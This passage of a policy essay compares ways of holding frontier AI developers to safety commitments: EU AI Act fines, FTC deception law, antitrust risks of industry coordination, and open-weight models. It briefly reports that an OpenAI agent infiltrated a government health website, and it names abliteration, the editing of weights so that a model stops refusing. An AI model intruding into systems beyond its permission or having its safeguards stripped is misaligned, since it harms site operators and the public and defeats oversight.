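The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties of any law in the table. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market.

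The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. If ignoring a test result were worth €100 million to that developer, the fine alone would deter it once the chance of having to pay reached

100 / 600 ≈ 17%

The Commission may impose much less than the maximum, and its powers are too new for companies to know how it will use them.

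The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed all three chapters when the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does, so declining to sign the Code frees a company from much less than declining to sign the Paris call.

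European law treats thresholds differently from California law. A company that follows the Code defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks it will accept, as Alder and Birch did. But the Act also requires the company to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could tell Birch that waiting for five successes is inadequate. Because the Act sets no numerical minimum, outsiders will learn what it requires only as the Commission decides cases and publishes its reasons.

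The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a company's model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist.

Australia may go further and make standards mandatory. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plans its government announced on 10 November 2026. Frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. They would also have to respond to updated standards, so a regulator could in principle set common minimum requirements and raise them as models improve. On the same day as the announcement, the government released a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated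 a government health website, and called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate. The government has not yet published draft legislation, a starting date or a definition of the models covered.

### Enforcing a promise as consumer deception

Voluntary promises may carry more legal weight than their authors intend. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that by making the White House commitments public, the companies may have allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish them for breaking their word. American law forbids deceptive business practices whether or not the company had any duty to make the claim in the first place. Under its long-standing policy, the FTC looks for three things:

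- a statement, omission or practice by the company;
- a likelihood that it will mislead consumers who act reasonably;
- a likelihood that it will affect their decisions, such as which product to buy.

Privacy policies followed this path. No general federal law required American websites to publish them, but the FTC could act against companies that published one and then broke it. It also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement whose members promised to follow European privacy principles.

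The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and can then seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order that resulted. This slow process is better suited to repeated mishandling of data than to a single release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

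Whether the FTC could act also depends on the wording. If Heron's developer advertised that it had completed every biological test in its framework but had skipped two, it would have made a false statement of fact. If it had promised only to keep risks "acceptable", the FTC would have trouble proving that anyone was misled. Deception law protects customers, and most of the people a pathogen would endanger are not customers. Those who are may choose an AI model for its price and quality and give little thought to its biological safeguards.

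Senate Bill 53 addresses part of this difficulty. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. California can therefore act on a false safety claim without arguing about why people bought the product.

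Cato likes the accord's flexibility but worries about how much discretion it gives the government. No document defines a "robust" internal control, and a company cannot know whether a favourable audit would protect it from legal action. Cato also asks whether sanctions would be limited to fines or include measures such as export controls, which could shut a company out of a market. An administration with this much discretion could pursue a company it disliked and overlook the same conduct by another. Companies that expected this would learn more from each enforcement decision about political favour than about safety.

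Neither the FTC nor California's rule on false statements would reach Birch. It told the truth about its weak threshold.

### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but questioned who would write them, who would have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with his claim that he objects to the process rather than to rules themselves.

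Smaller developers had similar complaints about the government. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the White House had met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies about how it would regulate frontier models, and that smaller companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Cato also criticises the accord for giving smaller and future developers no part in writing rules that may eventually govern them.

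Standards can hurt small competitors even if nobody intends it. Suppose certification costs $20 million per model. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue to certify one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. California avoids much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties, but those duties then wouldn't apply if one of these companies built a dangerous model. A standards body could instead charge fees in proportion to revenue.

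American courts have decided several cases in which companies misused safety standards against rivals. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), officials on a boiler-safety committee, one of whom worked for the leading maker of a safety device, helped produce a letter implying that a newcomer's version was unsafe. The leading maker's salespeople then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the newcomer's device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it was a non-profit and gained nothing from the scheme.

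In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had packed a meeting with new members to keep a plastic alternative out of the electrical code, and won the vote by 394 to 390. The Court found that they were not immune from antitrust law, but recognised that private safety standards can help competition if experts decide on the merits and the procedures prevent interested companies from biasing the result. The Standards Authority would be in a stronger legal position if it published its drafts, gave non-members a vote and let a rejected developer appeal to people who did not work for its competitors.

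Agreeing on when to release a model is also legally different from agreeing on how to test it. Sam Altman said in September that he wanted the industry to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". If competitors agree to delay products, they restrict supply, as cartels do, and a good motive may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

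Government supervision would also reduce this danger. Courts have shielded some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it closely. When the federal plan stalled, the AI companies therefore lost a source of credibility and some legal protection for coordination that could slow a race. Their request for a supervisor also counts somewhat against the cartel theory, since companies that only wanted to exclude rivals would have had less reason to ask for one, though they might still have hoped to influence it.

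### Developers that publish their weights

Developers who publish their models' weights cannot monitor or switch off copies that people have already downloaded, so they could not follow rules that require this. The Paris call avoids this problem by limiting its shutdown promise to models within a developer's control. Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, all of which publish or host open models, could therefore sign it.

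The signatories also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a method of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, and say they want to preserve the benefits of open models for research. They do not say what a developer should do when these concerns conflict, so a standards body would have to decide. Requiring every model to have safeguards that users cannot remove would effectively ban open weights, even for models too weak to cause a catastrophe, but applying the rule only above a capability threshold would leave most open models unaffected.

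Companies that keep their weights private would profit from a broad ban on releasing weights, and open-weight developers profit from having no rule, so both groups have a financial interest in where the threshold is set. Tests of particular models are better evidence than either group's general claims about openness.

### Whether industry standards delay public ones

US Senator Bernie Sanders called in September for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Stan reports that Bill Gates also considered self-regulation insufficient for AI. One worry is that a standards body or a signed accord will convince legislators that the problem is under control.

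The companies' defenders reply that industry can write usable standards sooner, because developers know how their models work and have the computers to test them. They add that a detailed law can be out of date before it takes effect. According to the National Law Review, a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than rules on how to build a model. Two timelines give some support to the claim that industry is faster. The White House signatories gave themselves 93 days to hire outside auditors, whereas the Commission gained its powers to fine these developers two years after the AI Act became law.

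However, the measures companies can deliver quickly may not be the ones outsiders need. The accord should soon produce six auditors and some internal standards, but no common threshold, published findings or penalty. Its signatories acknowledge that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense, but they do not commit to supporting such a law.

Financial accounting shows how a country can use industry's expertise and still have binding rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes standards that the SEC recognises as authoritative and that American listed companies must follow. Since 2002, listed companies have had to pay fees to fund the board, so none of them can punish it by withholding money. Governments could treat the Standards Authority in the same way. The Paris signatories have already promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities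 recognise.
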